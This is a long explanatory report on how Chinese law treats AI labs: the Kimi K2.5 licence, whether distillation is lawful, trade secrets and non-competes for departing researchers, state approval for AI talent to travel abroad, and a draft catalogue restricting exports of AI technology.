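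According to *Cursor's Kimi K2.5 Disclosure Miss, Explained*, Kimi K2.5's modified MIT licence requires a product to prominently display the name "Kimi K2.5" if it has more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. The article estimates Cursor's revenue at about $167 million a month, more than eight times the threshold. The requirement depends on the product's size, so Cursor wouldn't be exempt for having done a large share of the training itself.

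But Cursor may have had other permission. On 20 March, Moonshot's official account congratulated Cursor and said Cursor was using Kimi through Fireworks AI, which hosts models, under an "authorized commercial partnership". Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes the statement. Moonshot's employees had already deleted their posts about a violation.

A lab can offer a customer different terms from those in its public licence. Moonshot's statement didn't mention the display requirement, so it is unclear whether the Fireworks agreement had waived it. Either way, Moonshot had commercial reasons to avoid a dispute. A prominent American company had publicly credited it, and suing that company might have discouraged others from using Kimi.

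### Is it unlawful to distill a Chinese model in China?

Whether distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, is lawful in China depends largely on how the distiller obtained the outputs and what it agreed to. The closest guides are the published rulings on copied models and scraped videos, which don't deal with distillation itself.

**Breach of contract.** A company that opens an account with a lab accepts the lab's terms of service. If those terms forbid training other models on the answers and the company does it anyway, the lab can close the account and sue for its losses. The lab can't easily sue another company for breach of contract if that company bought the answers from the account holder.

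Chinese labs have set different terms for their open models. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 under the MIT licence and expressly allowed users to distill it. Alibaba's 2024 licence for Qwen 2.5 72B also allowed developers to train other models on its outputs, but anyone who distributed the resulting model had to display "Built with Qwen" or "Improved using Qwen". Moonshot requires large commercial products that use Kimi K2.5 to display the model's name. These terms apply to particular releases, and a lab can set stricter ones for its next model or its online service.

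**Unfair competition.** Breaking a service's terms isn't in itself unfair competition, but the methods a company uses might be. One media company had to pay 5 million yuan for copying more than 50,000 short videos, along with users' comments, from a competitor's app and showing them in its own. The Beijing casebook explains that courts look separately at how a company obtained data and how it used the data. Bypassing a login or another access control is usually improper. Even if a company obtained the data properly, it can be liable for using the data to build a substitute for the original service.

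The revised Anti-Unfair Competition Law, in force since 15 October 2025, makes the rule on access more explicit. Under Article 13, a business may not resort to fraud, coercion or the evasion of technical controls to obtain or use data that another business lawfully holds, if this harms the other business and disrupts competition.

Suppose a company in Shanghai opens 1,000 accounts under false names, collects 20 million answers from the Hangzhou lab's paid service and sells a cheaper model trained on them. The lab would have a fairly strong claim because the company used deception, evaded the lab's account limits and built a substitute. The claim would be much weaker if the company had used one account in its own name and the terms allowed distillation.

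Even in the first case, the company would have two reasonable defences. It could argue that the lab had sold the answers to its customers and no longer held them as its own data, and that the Douyin ruling doesn't apply because Yiruike used another company's structure and parameters directly, whereas a distiller trains new weights. The lab would reply that the distiller still avoided much of the development cost. The Douyin court gave weight to that kind of saving, but applying its reasoning to distillation would extend it significantly.

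Copyright is unlikely to help the lab much. The Beijing Internet Court has recognised copyright in an AI picture because of the user's creative input, which suggests that any rights in a model's answer may belong to the customer. According to Zhong Lun, a Hangzhou court held in a case about pictures of the character Ultraman that training on protected works can be fair use if the aim isn't to reproduce their original expression and the owner doesn't suffer unreasonable harm.

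**Permission to analyse products.** A distiller could cite Article 15 of the Trade Secret Provisions, which permits analysis of products obtained through public channels. The argument is stronger if the distiller downloaded open weights, because the model then clearly came from a public channel and recording its answers would be a way of analysing it. An online service customer never receives the model, so the argument is less convincing there. Article 15 is a defence only to trade secret claims, so it doesn't excuse breach of contract or fraud.

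Distilling a downloaded model is therefore probably lawful if its licence allows it, while using false accounts to build a competing model carries a serious legal risk. In either case, the lab may struggle to find out what happened. A student model can pick up its teacher's unusual mistakes from the answers alone, so the lab can't tell from matching behaviour whether somebody stole the weights, bought answers through false accounts or downloaded the model for free and ran it. To prove that the Shanghai company broke the rules, the Hangzhou lab would also need account records, payment details or a witness.

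## How do labs stop departing staff from taking know-how to a rival?

Under Article 15 of the Trade Secret Provisions, a researcher who joins a competitor may generally use the knowledge, skills and industry experience she gained at her old lab, and anything she could learn from public channels, but not the lab's secrets. Because a researcher's skills are hard to separate from the secrets she knows, labs also use contracts to keep some departing staff away from competitors for a while, and generous pay to discourage staff from leaving.

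### Skill or secret?

Suppose a researcher leaves the invented Hangzhou lab for its competitor in Shanghai. She takes no files but remembers a lot about how the lab trains its models. The table suggests how the law would probably treat what she knows.

| What she remembers | Probably free to use | Probably still the lab's secret |
|---|---|---|
| The learning-rate schedule, which sets how strongly each training step changes the weights | Raising the rate gently at the start and lowering it towards the end, which is standard practice | The exact rates and turning points that the lab found through expensive tests |
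| A method that failed | The general lesson that tricks which help small models often fail in large ones | The unpublished finding that one particular method makes training collapse above a certain size |
| The composition of a private dataset | Knowing how to test whether more code or mathematics would help | The sources, their proportions and the point at which the proportions change |

Article 12 forbids a departing employee from breaching a confidentiality duty by using or disclosing the lab's secrets, even if she carries them only in her memory. The duty can exist without a signed agreement if the lab's rules clearly told staff what to keep secret.

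The dataset is the easiest of these to classify, because she could not work out from experience what the Hangzhou lab had put in it. The schedule is harder to classify, because a good researcher might guess similar values and the Shanghai lab would have to adjust them for its own model.

Under Article 11, a company "uses" a secret if it adjusts its work on the basis of that secret, according to the translation in China IP Law Update. She may therefore be infringing if she tells her new colleagues not to waste chips on the failed method. But nobody is likely to notice if she never proposes it, and it is hard to see how the law could require her to suggest an experiment she knows will fail.

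These are predictions, because the closest real case involved documents rather than what an employee remembered. A senior algorithm expert surnamed Sun led development of a specialised AI review model at a company in Hangzhou. In December 2023, while still working there, he set up a second company using his wife's identity. Six months later he sent the second company's researchers his employer's prompt templates, review rules and data-labelling instructions, which they used to build a similar model.

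The Hangzhou market regulator fined him 350,000 yuan on 28 May 2026, according to China IP Law Update's *China's SAMR Finds That AI Prompts and Related Materials Can Be Protected* (2026). SAMR called it China's first case about trade secrets in a specialised large model. The materials were mostly ordinary language, not code. The regulator is handling the second company's conduct separately.

### Confidentiality agreements and non-competes

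A confidentiality agreement forbids an employee to reveal or misuse secrets, and the duty can continue after she leaves. A non-compete agreement forbids her to work for a competitor, or start a competing business, for a fixed period. Labs like non-competes because they are easier to enforce. The lab only has to show where she works, whereas a secrecy claim requires evidence of what she told her new colleagues.

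Both tools rest on Articles 23 and 24 of the Labour Contract Law, in force since 2008. The official English text, the National People's Congress' *Labor Contract Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015), limits non-competes to senior managers, senior technical staff and others with a duty of confidentiality. A non-compete can last at most two years after the job ends. The employer pays monthly compensation during that time, and an employee who breaks the agreement owes the penalty it sets.

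Chen Yifang, a chief judge at the Supreme People's Court, said many employers had made staff sign non-competes indiscriminately and had set exorbitant penalties, according to China Services Info's *Top court interpretation curbs misuse of non-compete clause*. Under Article 13 of the court's second interpretation on labour disputes, in force since 1 September 2025, a non-compete doesn't bind an employee who had no access to secrets. Courts can also cut back a clause that is too long or too broad for what the employee knew. The court explained that employers may still ban staff from working for competitors while they are still employed, without paying them extra, according to China IP Law Update's *China's Supreme People's Court Limits Non-Competes to be Consistent with Employee Access* (2025).

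The labour ministry followed on 4 September 2025 with more detailed guidance, which the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *PRC compliance guidelines for non-compete restraints* describes as not legally binding. The ministry's guidelines recommend the following:

- Employers should first try other protections, such as limiting access and encrypting data (Article 6).
- They should name the competitors covered if they can, and give good reasons for any nationwide or worldwide ban (Article 10).
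- Monthly compensation should generally be at least 30% of the employee's average monthly pay over the previous year, and at least the local minimum wage. If the non-compete lasts more than a year, it should generally be at least 50% (Article 13).
- The penalty for a breach should generally be no more than five times the total compensation (Article 14).
- An employee may stop complying if payment is more than a month late and a reminder has no effect, or if it is more than three months late (Article 17).

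A lab would have to pay a researcher who earned 100,000 yuan a month at least 360,000 yuan for a one-year non-compete, and the penalty for breaking it could reach 1.8 million. For a two-year non-compete, the lab would have to pay at least 1.2 million, and the penalty could reach 6 million.

Those penalties would frighten most employees, but they are small compared with the pay of the people labs most want to keep. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) puts annual packages for elite specialists at up to 20 million yuan. At that rate, the researcher could pay the 1.8 million yuan penalty with little more than a month's earnings, or her new employer could pay it. But paying doesn't necessarily free her, because under the guidelines her old employer can also hold her to the agreement and claim any loss above the penalty.

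### How the companies enforce them

Alibaba's dispute with Zhou Chang is the best-known example among Chinese AI labs. Zhou led the team behind Alibaba's Tongyi models, which include Qwen. He reportedly joined ByteDance in October 2024 for an eight-figure annual salary, and more than ten colleagues reportedly moved with him. According to TechNode's *ByteDance recruits Alibaba's large model leader amid dispute* (2024), unnamed sources said the following month that Alibaba had begun arbitration against him for breaking a non-compete. The reports don't give an outcome.

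Alibaba may have hoped to discourage others from resigning, but senior staff kept leaving, and a non-compete can only restrict where they work next. Lin Junyang, the technical leader of Qwen, and Yu Bowen, who ran the later stages of its training, both resigned on 4 March 2026. Caixin's *Alibaba's AI Model Chief Resigns* (2026) reports that a senior coding researcher had left in January.

DeepSeek has lost people too. *ByteDance Hires Top AI Researcher From DeepSeek* (Wang, 2026) cites a Chinese press report that ByteDance hired DeepSeek researcher Guo Daya for a package that could average 100 million yuan a year. Li Liang, a vice-president at ByteDance's Douyin Group, denied the figure, and the Russian technology site Ferra.ru noted that the company hadn't confirmed the move. Neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot is publicly known to have brought a non-compete claim against a former researcher.

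Courts have been harsher on departing staff outside AI research. In 2021 a Beijing court ordered a former Tencent editor to pay 1.1 million yuan for joining ByteDance during a six-month non-compete. That sum included the compensation Tencent had already paid him, according to the South China Morning Post's *Former Tencent employee ordered to pay US$167,000 for breaching non-compete pact*.

The e-commerce company Pinduoduo pursued a man over a non-compete agreement after he had spent a year there in an entry-level job. After arbitration he owed the company about twice what he had earned that year, according to a Financial Times investigation carried by the NZ Herald. He probably knew few secrets worth protecting, so he would have had a better chance of escaping the agreement under the 2025 interpretation.

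KrASIA's *China's tech workers trapped in jobs by noncompete contracts* cites court documents showing that ByteDance and other technology companies secretly filmed or recorded former employees to find out where they worked, and that courts often accept such evidence. The labour ministry's guidelines recommend less intrusive methods, such as asking departing staff to report their new jobs and checking public information.

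A departing employee can also argue that the new employer isn't a competitor. Taylor Wessing's *Non-competition agreement under Chinese employment law regime* (2023) explains that under Guiding Case 190 of the Supreme People's Court, judges examine whether the two companies actually compete. This argument might work for an engineer who moved from a language model lab to a hospital software firm, but it would be hard to make for one who moved from Alibaba's model team to ByteDance's.

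### Exit checks and divided projects

Most of what a lab can do about a departing researcher, it has to do before her last day. Besides the return and deletion of secrets, Article 9 of the Trade Secret Provisions mentions having leavers register what they have handled. For the Hangzhou researcher, a careful exit might go like this:

1. The lab checks its logs for unusual downloads in her last few months, since people often decide to leave well before they resign.
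2. She lists the datasets, training recipes and unreleased models she has worked on, and signs the list.
3. She returns her devices and deletes any copies from private accounts, and the lab cancels her access.
4. Her managers decide whether she knows enough to justify a non-compete. If not, the lab releases her in writing and saves the compensation.
5. If she is joining a competitor, the lab writes to that company about her confidentiality duties, without describing the secrets.

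The signed list makes it hard for her to claim later that nobody told her the data recipe was secret. The letter makes it harder for her new employer to claim ignorance.

Dividing projects into compartments limits what any one person can take. If one team chooses the training data and another designs the architecture, someone who leaves either team knows only part of how the model is made. The division also makes problems harder to solve, because researchers often need to see both the data and the design to recognise that an apparent design fault comes from the data. It also reduces the number of staff the lab can bind with a non-compete, since the rule covers only people with access to its secrets. It is not publicly known how strictly the leading Chinese labs divide their work.

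Many leaks also happen while people are still employed. ByteDance filed 12 civil suits in 2025 against staff it accused of leaking confidential information, sometimes through paid consultations with outsiders, according to Dao Insights' *China's tech giants are closing ranks on corruption*. In the last quarter of that year, it dismissed nine people for lending out company devices or accounts on Feishu, its workplace software. When employees commit serious misconduct, ByteDance also cancels their stock options and reports them to an alliance of companies, according to Gülen (2025) in *ByteDance fires 120 employees in major 2025 ethics crackdown*. Dao Insights calls the alliance's list a shared blacklist. Losing the options could hurt a well-paid researcher more than a court judgment would.

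### Paying people to stay

ByteDance offers staff in its Seed division virtual stock called "Doubao shares", after its chatbot. Employees can take their year-end bonuses in these shares, and the returns reportedly don't depend on ByteDance's other businesses, according to Jiemian's *ByteDance AI staff can opt to receive bonuses in "Doubao shares"*.

ByteDance sets the price of its Doubao virtual shares. It raised the price from $13.08 in April 2026 to $14.85 in June and $17.02 in August, according to The Standard's *ByteDance hikes Doubao virtual share price nearly 15pc to boost AI talent* (2026). An employee with 10,000 shares would have gained $39,400 on paper in four months. New grants were expected to make up only about 5% of total pay for certain employees, though some could also swap up to 30% of their cash salary for shares.

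Stock discourages people from leaving if they have to wait for the money. Li, the Douyin vice-president, said Seed staff could in theory earn hundreds of millions of yuan by cashing in options after four years. But a rival can offer to replace whatever someone gives up by leaving.

ChinaTechNews reported that nearly 70 technical specialists left Seed in the year to November 2026, and that about 30 of them joined Tencent. One was Feng Jiashi, who had led Seed's basic research on vision and now heads Tencent's multimodal team, which works on models that handle images as well as text. The scheme didn't prevent these departures, though it may have persuaded others to stay.

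### When the new employer is liable

The Hangzhou lab may have more success pursuing the company that hired its researcher. Article 14 makes a company liable if it uses a secret that it knew or should have known was taken unlawfully. Officials consider how confidential the information was, how the company got it and what it paid, the company's relationship with the secret's owner, and normal practice in the industry.

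If the Shanghai lab pays the researcher well and sets her to work on a new problem, it has done nothing wrong. But if it promises her a bonus for reproducing the Hangzhou lab's data recipe within a month, the promise itself could be evidence against it, because Article 13 forbids companies to induce a breach of confidentiality with money or job offers. The case is less clear if she produces an unusually complete recipe in her first week and her manager asks no questions. A manager at a competing lab would know that such recipes take months of testing, so officials could reasonably conclude that he should have been suspicious.

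An honest employer can protect itself fairly cheaply by asking new staff about their non-competes, telling them in writing not to bring files from their old job, and keeping them off projects that closely match their previous work for a few months.

Courts can punish aggressive recruitment even without proof that the new employer obtained a trade secret. DLA Piper describes a dispute between two companies that had settled an earlier trade secret case by agreeing not to hire each other's staff. One then hired more than 20 of the other's former employees, including department heads, and hid some of the moves by having third parties sign the contracts and pay the salaries. The first court dismissed the claim, but a Suzhou appeal court found unfair competition and awarded 1 million yuan. The earlier agreement made the case unusually strong, and most AI labs that recruit from one another have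 no known agreement of this kind.

### The campaign against "malicious poaching"

On 1 June 2026, the day the Trade Secret Provisions took effect, SAMR began a month-long campaign covering AI, semiconductors and biomedicine. SAMR promised to crack down on "malicious poaching" and on employees who take secrets to a new job, NDTV Profit reports. The campaign was the fourth of its kind and combined enforcement with advice to companies, according to Digital Watch's *China tightens controls on technology leaks with updated secrecy laws* (2026).

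The campaign didn't make it illegal to hire from a competitor. The Provisions don't use the phrase "malicious poaching", so officials still have to show that somebody took, disclosed or used a secret, or induced another person to do so. A lab that only offered double the salary should have been safe, although the phrase may have made some recruiters more cautious.

SAMR published Sun's case in August as one of six examples, but his fine predates the campaign. SAMR also plans to strengthen enforcement in AI and work more closely with criminal authorities, according to MLex's *China to tighten trade-secret enforcement, deepen coordination among authorities* (2026). Criminal cases remain uncommon. Prosecutors across China accepted 488 trade secret cases in all industries between 2023 and June 2026, about 140 a year, according to the Supreme People's Procuratorate's *SPP calls for synergy in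 trade secret protection to safeguard genuine innovation* (2026).

### Does it help to keep people where they are?

Companies argue that they will invest less in research if competitors can hire the people who know the results. The Shanghai lab could pay one researcher 5 million yuan a year and learn what the Hangzhou lab spent 80 million on failed training runs to find out. But it would be wasteful for the industry if both labs spent 80 million on the same mistakes. Hiring between rivals has both helped and hurt ByteDance, which gained Zhou's team from Alibaba and lost some 30 people to Tencent.

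American research supports part of each argument. Michigan began to allow non-competes in 1985, apparently by accident, when it repealed an older law. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009) found that inventors there afterwards changed employers less often than inventors in comparable states. *The Impact of Restricting Labor Mobility on Corporate Investment and Entrepreneurship* (Jeffers, 2024) studied later changes in several states. Where non-competes became easier to enforce, established companies in knowledge-intensive industries invested more, but fewer new companies started.

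The second finding matters for China because DeepSeek, Moonshot and other young labs need experienced people, but the American results may not apply well there. Chinese employers have to pay for a non-compete, which gives them a reason to bind fewer people, while American employers often don't. Chinese labour law also applies nationwide, so researchers can't compare neighbouring provinces with opposite rules. The departures from Seed fit the legal scholar Li-Wen Lin's observation that China's technology industry has combined enforceable non-competes with rapid job changes, which looks puzzling from Silicon Valley.

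Long non-competes seem hard to justify in AI. Training ideas can lose their value within weeks, and under the labour ministry's guidelines, the length of a non-compete should reflect how long the secret will matter. For the few people who know a whole training recipe, six months away from competitors would give a lab much of the protection of two years, while restricting the researcher for a quarter as long.

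## Why do leading AI researchers need permission to leave China?

Some of China's leading AI researchers, founders and executives need government approval before they travel abroad, according to press reports from 2026. The government has not published a rule defining who needs it. The approval requirement can stop moves abroad that a non-compete might not, because a Chinese lab would struggle to enforce a non-compete against a researcher who had already moved to California, where state law makes most of them void.

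### From advice to approval

On 28 February 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were telling top AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States. Timsina (2025), in *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns*, reports that the advice also covered American allies, unless a trip was absolutely necessary. Executives who travelled had to report their plans beforehand and tell officials on their return what they had done and whom they had met. According to the Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Authorities Instruct AI Entrepreneurs to Avoid Visiting the US*, officials gave these instructions in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang, the home province of Alibaba and DeepSeek, but did not impose a ban.

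Some of DeepSeek's staff soon faced tighter limits. Osawa and Liu's *DeepSeek, a National Treasure in China, is Now Being Closely Guarded*, published by The Information in March 2025, reported that executives had forbidden some research and development staff to travel freely. According to NDTV's account of the same report, High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns DeepSeek, was holding key employees' passports so that they couldn't leave the country without approval. The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* notes that it was unclear whether the company or the government had ordered the restrictions, or how many of DeepSeek's roughly 130 employees they affected.

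Bloomberg reported on 26 May 2026 that government agencies had gone beyond advice and begun telling selected people at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, that they needed permission before going abroad. The Straits Times carried the story as *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, which says that officials chose people for their importance to the country, not just for their seniority or employer. Some engineers already had to report their trips, but not necessarily wait for approval. China has long restricted travel by nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and executives of state firms, but restricting employees of private companies was unusual.

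In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives now also needed permission to leave China, even for short trips (The Business Times, *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*, 2026). It was unclear whether this applied to every restricted person's family, and officials planned to add more names over time.

All of these reports rely on unnamed sources, but they are consistent with one another and come from three separate news organisations. Bloomberg published two of them, and the industry ministry didn't respond to its questions about either. There is no public list of who needs permission, so a researcher at Moonshot or Z.ai may learn that she does only when an official tells her.

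### What the state fears from a trip

Suppose a senior researcher at the invented Hangzhou lab wants to attend a conference in the United States. The most obvious risk is that an American company will offer her a job. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that American technology companies were offering "sport star salaries" of tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Few Chinese labs could match such an offer. Walsh said he was not surprised that China wanted to stop people from leaving.

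American authorities might also detain her. The Wall Street Journal's sources said Beijing feared the United States would use a detained executive as a bargaining chip, and they compared this with the case of Meng Wanzhou. Canada arrested Meng, a senior Huawei executive, in 2018 at the request of the United States.

A border search is a lesser danger. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) reports that Chinese engineers and researchers said American customs officials had confiscated and searched their devices or those of friends and colleagues. The Hangzhou lab can reduce this risk and still let her travel by giving her an empty laptop and no remote access to its servers.

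A researcher who travels abroad still takes what she knows with her. An official might question her about her employer, or another researcher might describe a new training method over dinner. If he says the method fails in large models and she doesn't look surprised, her reaction suggests that her lab has already tested it. Most of her experience is harder to pass on in conversation, so a foreign lab would gain much more by hiring her than by talking to her.

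Travel approval is better at preventing recruitment than leaks. A researcher could reveal a failed experiment without leaving China, on a video call from Hangzhou or to a foreign visitor in Beijing. But requiring approval lets the state keep her general skills and experience in the country, even though the Trade Secret Provisions allow her to take them to another employer.

### Which laws could stop a private employee?

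Article 3 of the Exit and Entry Administration Law protects citizens' lawful right to leave and enter the country (English text in Refworld's *Exit and Entry Administration Law of the People's Republic of China* (2012)). Several other provisions limit that right, and all those in the table are in force.

| Rule | What it allows | Could it reach a private lab's employee? |
|---|---|---|
| Exit and Entry Administration Law, Article 12(5), since July 2013 | Central government departments may stop a citizen whose departure may endanger national security or interests | Yes, even if she has broken no rule |
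| State Council Order 841, Article 4, since 15 September 2026 | MOFCOM and other departments may stop a citizen who has broken export control or technology trade rules and may endanger industrial or technological security | Yes, after a violation |
| Counter-Espionage Law, Article 33, since July 2023 | The Ministry of State Security may stop a citizen, for a limited period, who may endanger national security or cause major losses to national interests after leaving | Yes, even if nobody suspects her of spying |
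| Law on Guarding State Secrets, current version since May 2024 | People whose posts involve state secrets need approval to go abroad | Only if her job involves state secrets |
| Rules for public officials | Their organisations may approve private trips and hold passports | Usually not, unless she also has a public post |

Article 12 can also affect a researcher in an ordinary dispute with her employer. It bars criminal suspects from leaving China and lets a court stop someone involved in an unfinished civil case from leaving (translation in China Daily, 2021). A lab that sued a departing researcher over trade secrets might therefore ask the court to keep her in China.

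Premier Li Qiang signed Order 841, the newest of these rules, in July 2026 (Xinhua, *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration*, 2026). Specialists disagree about how far it goes. CISTEC, a Japanese export control organisation, reads Article 4 as a clear legal basis for stopping people who may threaten national security from leaving, even if they haven't broken export control or similar rules. Song and Guan (2026), of the law firm Han Kun, say the technology clause requires both a violation and a possible danger to industrial or technological security. They add that the state cannot stop someone solely because of their occupation or employer.

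The clause's wording supports Song and Guan. In Sinocism's translation, *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), it applies to a citizen who "violates export control, technology import-export administration, or other regulations". But a violation may be easy to commit, because Song and Guan advise companies to check whether even a conversation abroad could count as a transfer of controlled technology.

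Even on the narrower reading, a researcher who has violated nothing can still be stopped from leaving, because Article 12(5) of the older law doesn't require a violation. The authorities had already stopped two of Manus's founders from leaving months before Order 841 took effect. For AI researchers, the order mostly makes explicit one use of an existing power, although *China's new exit and entry regulation* (Zhou, 2026) describes it as expanding the grounds for exit bans.

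None of this fully explains the approvals that Bloomberg described. Articles 12 and 4 let officials stop a particular person from leaving, but they don't require anyone to ask permission first, and Song and Guan say that Order 841 creates no new general approval system. The state secrets law does require advance approval. It would be a natural basis for the approvals if officials had classed some of a lab's work as secret, but no public evidence shows that they have done this at Alibaba or DeepSeek. The approvals may instead rest on informal instructions, which people obey because officials could otherwise impose a formal ban.

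The rules for public officials are a poor fit for most private employees. They can cover managers of state-owned enterprises and of public universities or research institutes. Song and Guan say the test is what a person's position involves, not just what type of organisation she works for, so a lab's chief scientist who also ran a university institute might fall under the rules.

The legal basis for holding DeepSeek employees' passports is even weaker. China's Passport Law forbids organisations and individuals from unlawfully holding someone's passport. High-Flyer could say that its employees handed over their passports voluntarily, but an employee who fears for her job may not feel free to refuse.

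### Can a restricted researcher appeal?

A researcher under a formal exit ban has some rights on paper. Article 6 of Order 841 requires the department that imposed the ban to tell her in writing the facts, reasons and legal basis for it, and how she can challenge it. Under China's general laws on administrative disputes, she can usually ask a ministry to reconsider its own decision or sue the ministry.

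However, the department may withhold the notice if it could affect national security or a criminal investigation. National security is the most likely reason for stopping an AI researcher, so this exception could apply to most of the researchers who need the notice. Border officers tell a researcher only what the department has authorised them to say. Song and Guan write that she should get the notice before the ban begins, but Article 6 doesn't require this, so she could first learn of the ban at the airport.

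The technology clause also sets no maximum length for a ban. A separate part of Article 4 allows bans of six months to three years for citizens who commit offences abroad that endanger national security. The advocacy group Human Rights in China criticised that part because officials can impose a ban without a court, a charge or a defence (HRIC (2026)). The same objection applies to the technology clause, because ministries also decide those bans.

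Someone who merely needs approval may be in a worse position than someone under a formal ban. If an official tells the Hangzhou researcher by phone that this isn't a good time to travel, she may have no written decision to challenge in court. She could go to the airport anyway, and border officers would have no ban to enforce unless a department had issued one. But few founders would try this when their companies also need the government's permission to export technology or accept foreign investment.

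### Do the limits keep talent in China?

The best data on where Chinese AI researchers work predates the approval requirement. The Economist studied almost 4,000 researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in December 2025. Of those with a first degree from China, 68% had stayed in the country, up from 58% in 2022 and about a third in 2019. Of the Chinese researchers in the study with foreign graduate degrees, 28% had returned to China, up from 12% in 2019.

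China was therefore keeping more of its researchers before it required them to get permission to leave. The Economist's interviewees mentioned good jobs, interesting work and being near their families, while funding cuts, visa problems and suspicion had made the United States less attractive. This weakens the case for strict limits, although the government could argue that Chinese labs have more to lose now than in 2019.

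Most Chinese researchers who had already settled in the United States stayed there. Sheehan and Zhuang followed 100 of them who had papers at NeurIPS in 2019, and found that 87 still worked at American institutions in 2025. Ten had gone to China and three had gone elsewhere. One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and founded Moonshot in 2023. A policy that deterred even a few people like him from returning could deprive China of a leading lab.

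DeepSeek depends on both home-grown staff and returnees. The Hoover Institution (2026) examined 356 authors of the company's main papers. Of the 271 whose affiliations it could trace, 145 had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. The 80 who had worked or studied at American institutions were the most cited group, and most were now in China. Of the authors who had moved between countries, 70.3% ended up in China, but this is weak evidence about Chinese researchers in general, because everyone in the sample had contributed to a Chinese company's papers.

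Travel limits can stop a researcher in Hangzhou from leaving China. They don't bind a Chinese doctoral student in Pittsburgh, but they may now make her hesitate to go home. If she returned and did well, she might need permission to visit her former colleagues, and her husband might need it to take a holiday abroad. Walsh said China had done a very good job of attracting talent back, but joked that these returns might now be "one way journeys".

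There are early signs that the limits are discouraging people from returning to China. Several recent arrivals in Singapore gave the restrictions on relatives as a reason not to go back, according to Hindustan Times' *China’s AI entrepreneurs are trying to leave the country*. One called life in China suffocating. But these are a few people who had already left, and the article also gives money as a major reason for moving. The managers of one Singapore company thought their company would be worth 10 to 15 times as much in the United States as in China.

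There is also little evidence of missed meetings. The Wall Street Journal reported that the founder of a major Chinese AI startup cancelled a trip to the US in 2024 on Beijing's instructions. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, declined an invitation to the Paris AI summit in February 2025, but nobody has shown that officials told him to. Researchers who stay in China can still read foreign papers, but they miss the informal conversations in which people explain what they left out.

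Li, a specialist at RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, calls this kind of knowledge the "tacit layer" and says it stops moving when researchers do. The loss affects both countries, since a Chinese researcher who can't go abroad can't share her experience there or learn from other people's. In ChinaTechNews' *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), Li expects elite researchers and founders to keep crossing borders more easily than students and mid-career engineers. The approval requirement could reverse that pattern within China, because it singles out the elite.

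That gives ambitious engineers a reason to leave early. A 25-year-old who has just graduated is unlikely to be on any list and can take a job in Singapore or California. If she stays for ten years and becomes one of the few people who can run a very large training project, she may need permission to attend a conference abroad. The Straits Times warns that the policy may force engineers with global ambitions to decide sooner whether to leave. The extension to families makes waiting riskier for anyone who expects to marry or have children.

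## Which AI technology needs a licence to leave China?

A Chinese company needs a licence to export some AI technology, including the kind of algorithm that picks videos for TikTok's users. Large language models are not yet on the list of technologies that need one. In Announcement 48, the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding the biggest and highest-ranked models, and the code and methods behind them, and told companies to register such exports in the meantime.

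### The export catalogue

Under Article 20 of the Foreign Trade Law, MOFCOM and other departments keep a list of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. The law and the State Council's regulations on technology trade create three classes:

- *Free* technology is everything not on the list. The exporter only has to register the contract.
- *Restricted* technology needs a licence. The exporter must get approval in principle before it starts serious negotiations with the foreign side, and then a licence for the signed contract.
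- *Prohibited* technology may not leave China at all.

A company can export technology without selling it. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal says that licensing a patent, passing on a technical secret or providing a technical service can all count as exports. A lab therefore can't avoid the rules by keeping ownership of a model and only letting a foreign company run it.

The catalogue first mattered to the AI industry in 2020. The first Trump administration had threatened to ban TikTok unless ByteDance sold the app's American business, and in August Beijing revised the catalogue to restrict technology for recommending personalised content based on data analysis, which describes TikTok's feed well. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes the addition more broadly, as algorithms. ByteDance could still sell the business, but it now needed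 the Chinese government's permission to include the algorithm, which was much of what a buyer would have been paying for.

Later revisions mostly concerned manufacturing. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export [July 2025]*, a translation by a research centre at Georgetown University, includes new entries on making lithium-ion batteries. ChinaTalk describes the recent catalogue as a list of technologies that China dominates, giving it leverage over other countries. Large language models fit that description less well, because American companies also make strong ones.

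### How the 2026 draft took shape

In mid-2026 MOFCOM met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to Chinese AI and punishing theft of the technology. A legal roundtable proposed sorting open-source AI into tiers.

Officials started work on the catalogue in the first half of the year and asked research institutes, industry bodies and leading companies to assess it, according to the state media account Yuyuan Tantian (2026). Liu Jing and Liu Hongmei, two lawyers from the Beijing firm Dacheng who took part, said that the technical criteria for AI kept changing to match the industry's progress, and that the published version reflected many of the companies' suggestions. A state outlet has reason to describe the process as harmonious, but the draft is consistent with the lawyers' account because it does not restrict selling access to models online, the labs' simplest way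 of earning money abroad.

The draft includes only part of what the meetings covered. It creates no new penalty for theft, because the catalogue regulates exporters. Trade secret and criminal laws still apply to someone who steals a model. The draft also doesn't sort open models into tiers by ability.

### The proposed entries

Announcement 48 would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. Jincheng Tongda & Neal count 6 AI entries whose export MOFCOM would prohibit and 17 whose export it would restrict. The table condenses these AI entries, following the summary in Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), so one cell may cover several entries.

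| Field | Proposed ban | Proposed licence |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | Models offered as a service after training on core data | Models offered as a service after training on important data; core technology of models that pass any of three tests |
| Agents | High-performance agents for critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems | Planning, teamwork between agents, tool use and strategic decision-making above set levels |
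| Cybersecurity | Technology that writes and disguises malicious code and could attack the same sensitive systems | AI-assisted discovery of software flaws above set levels |
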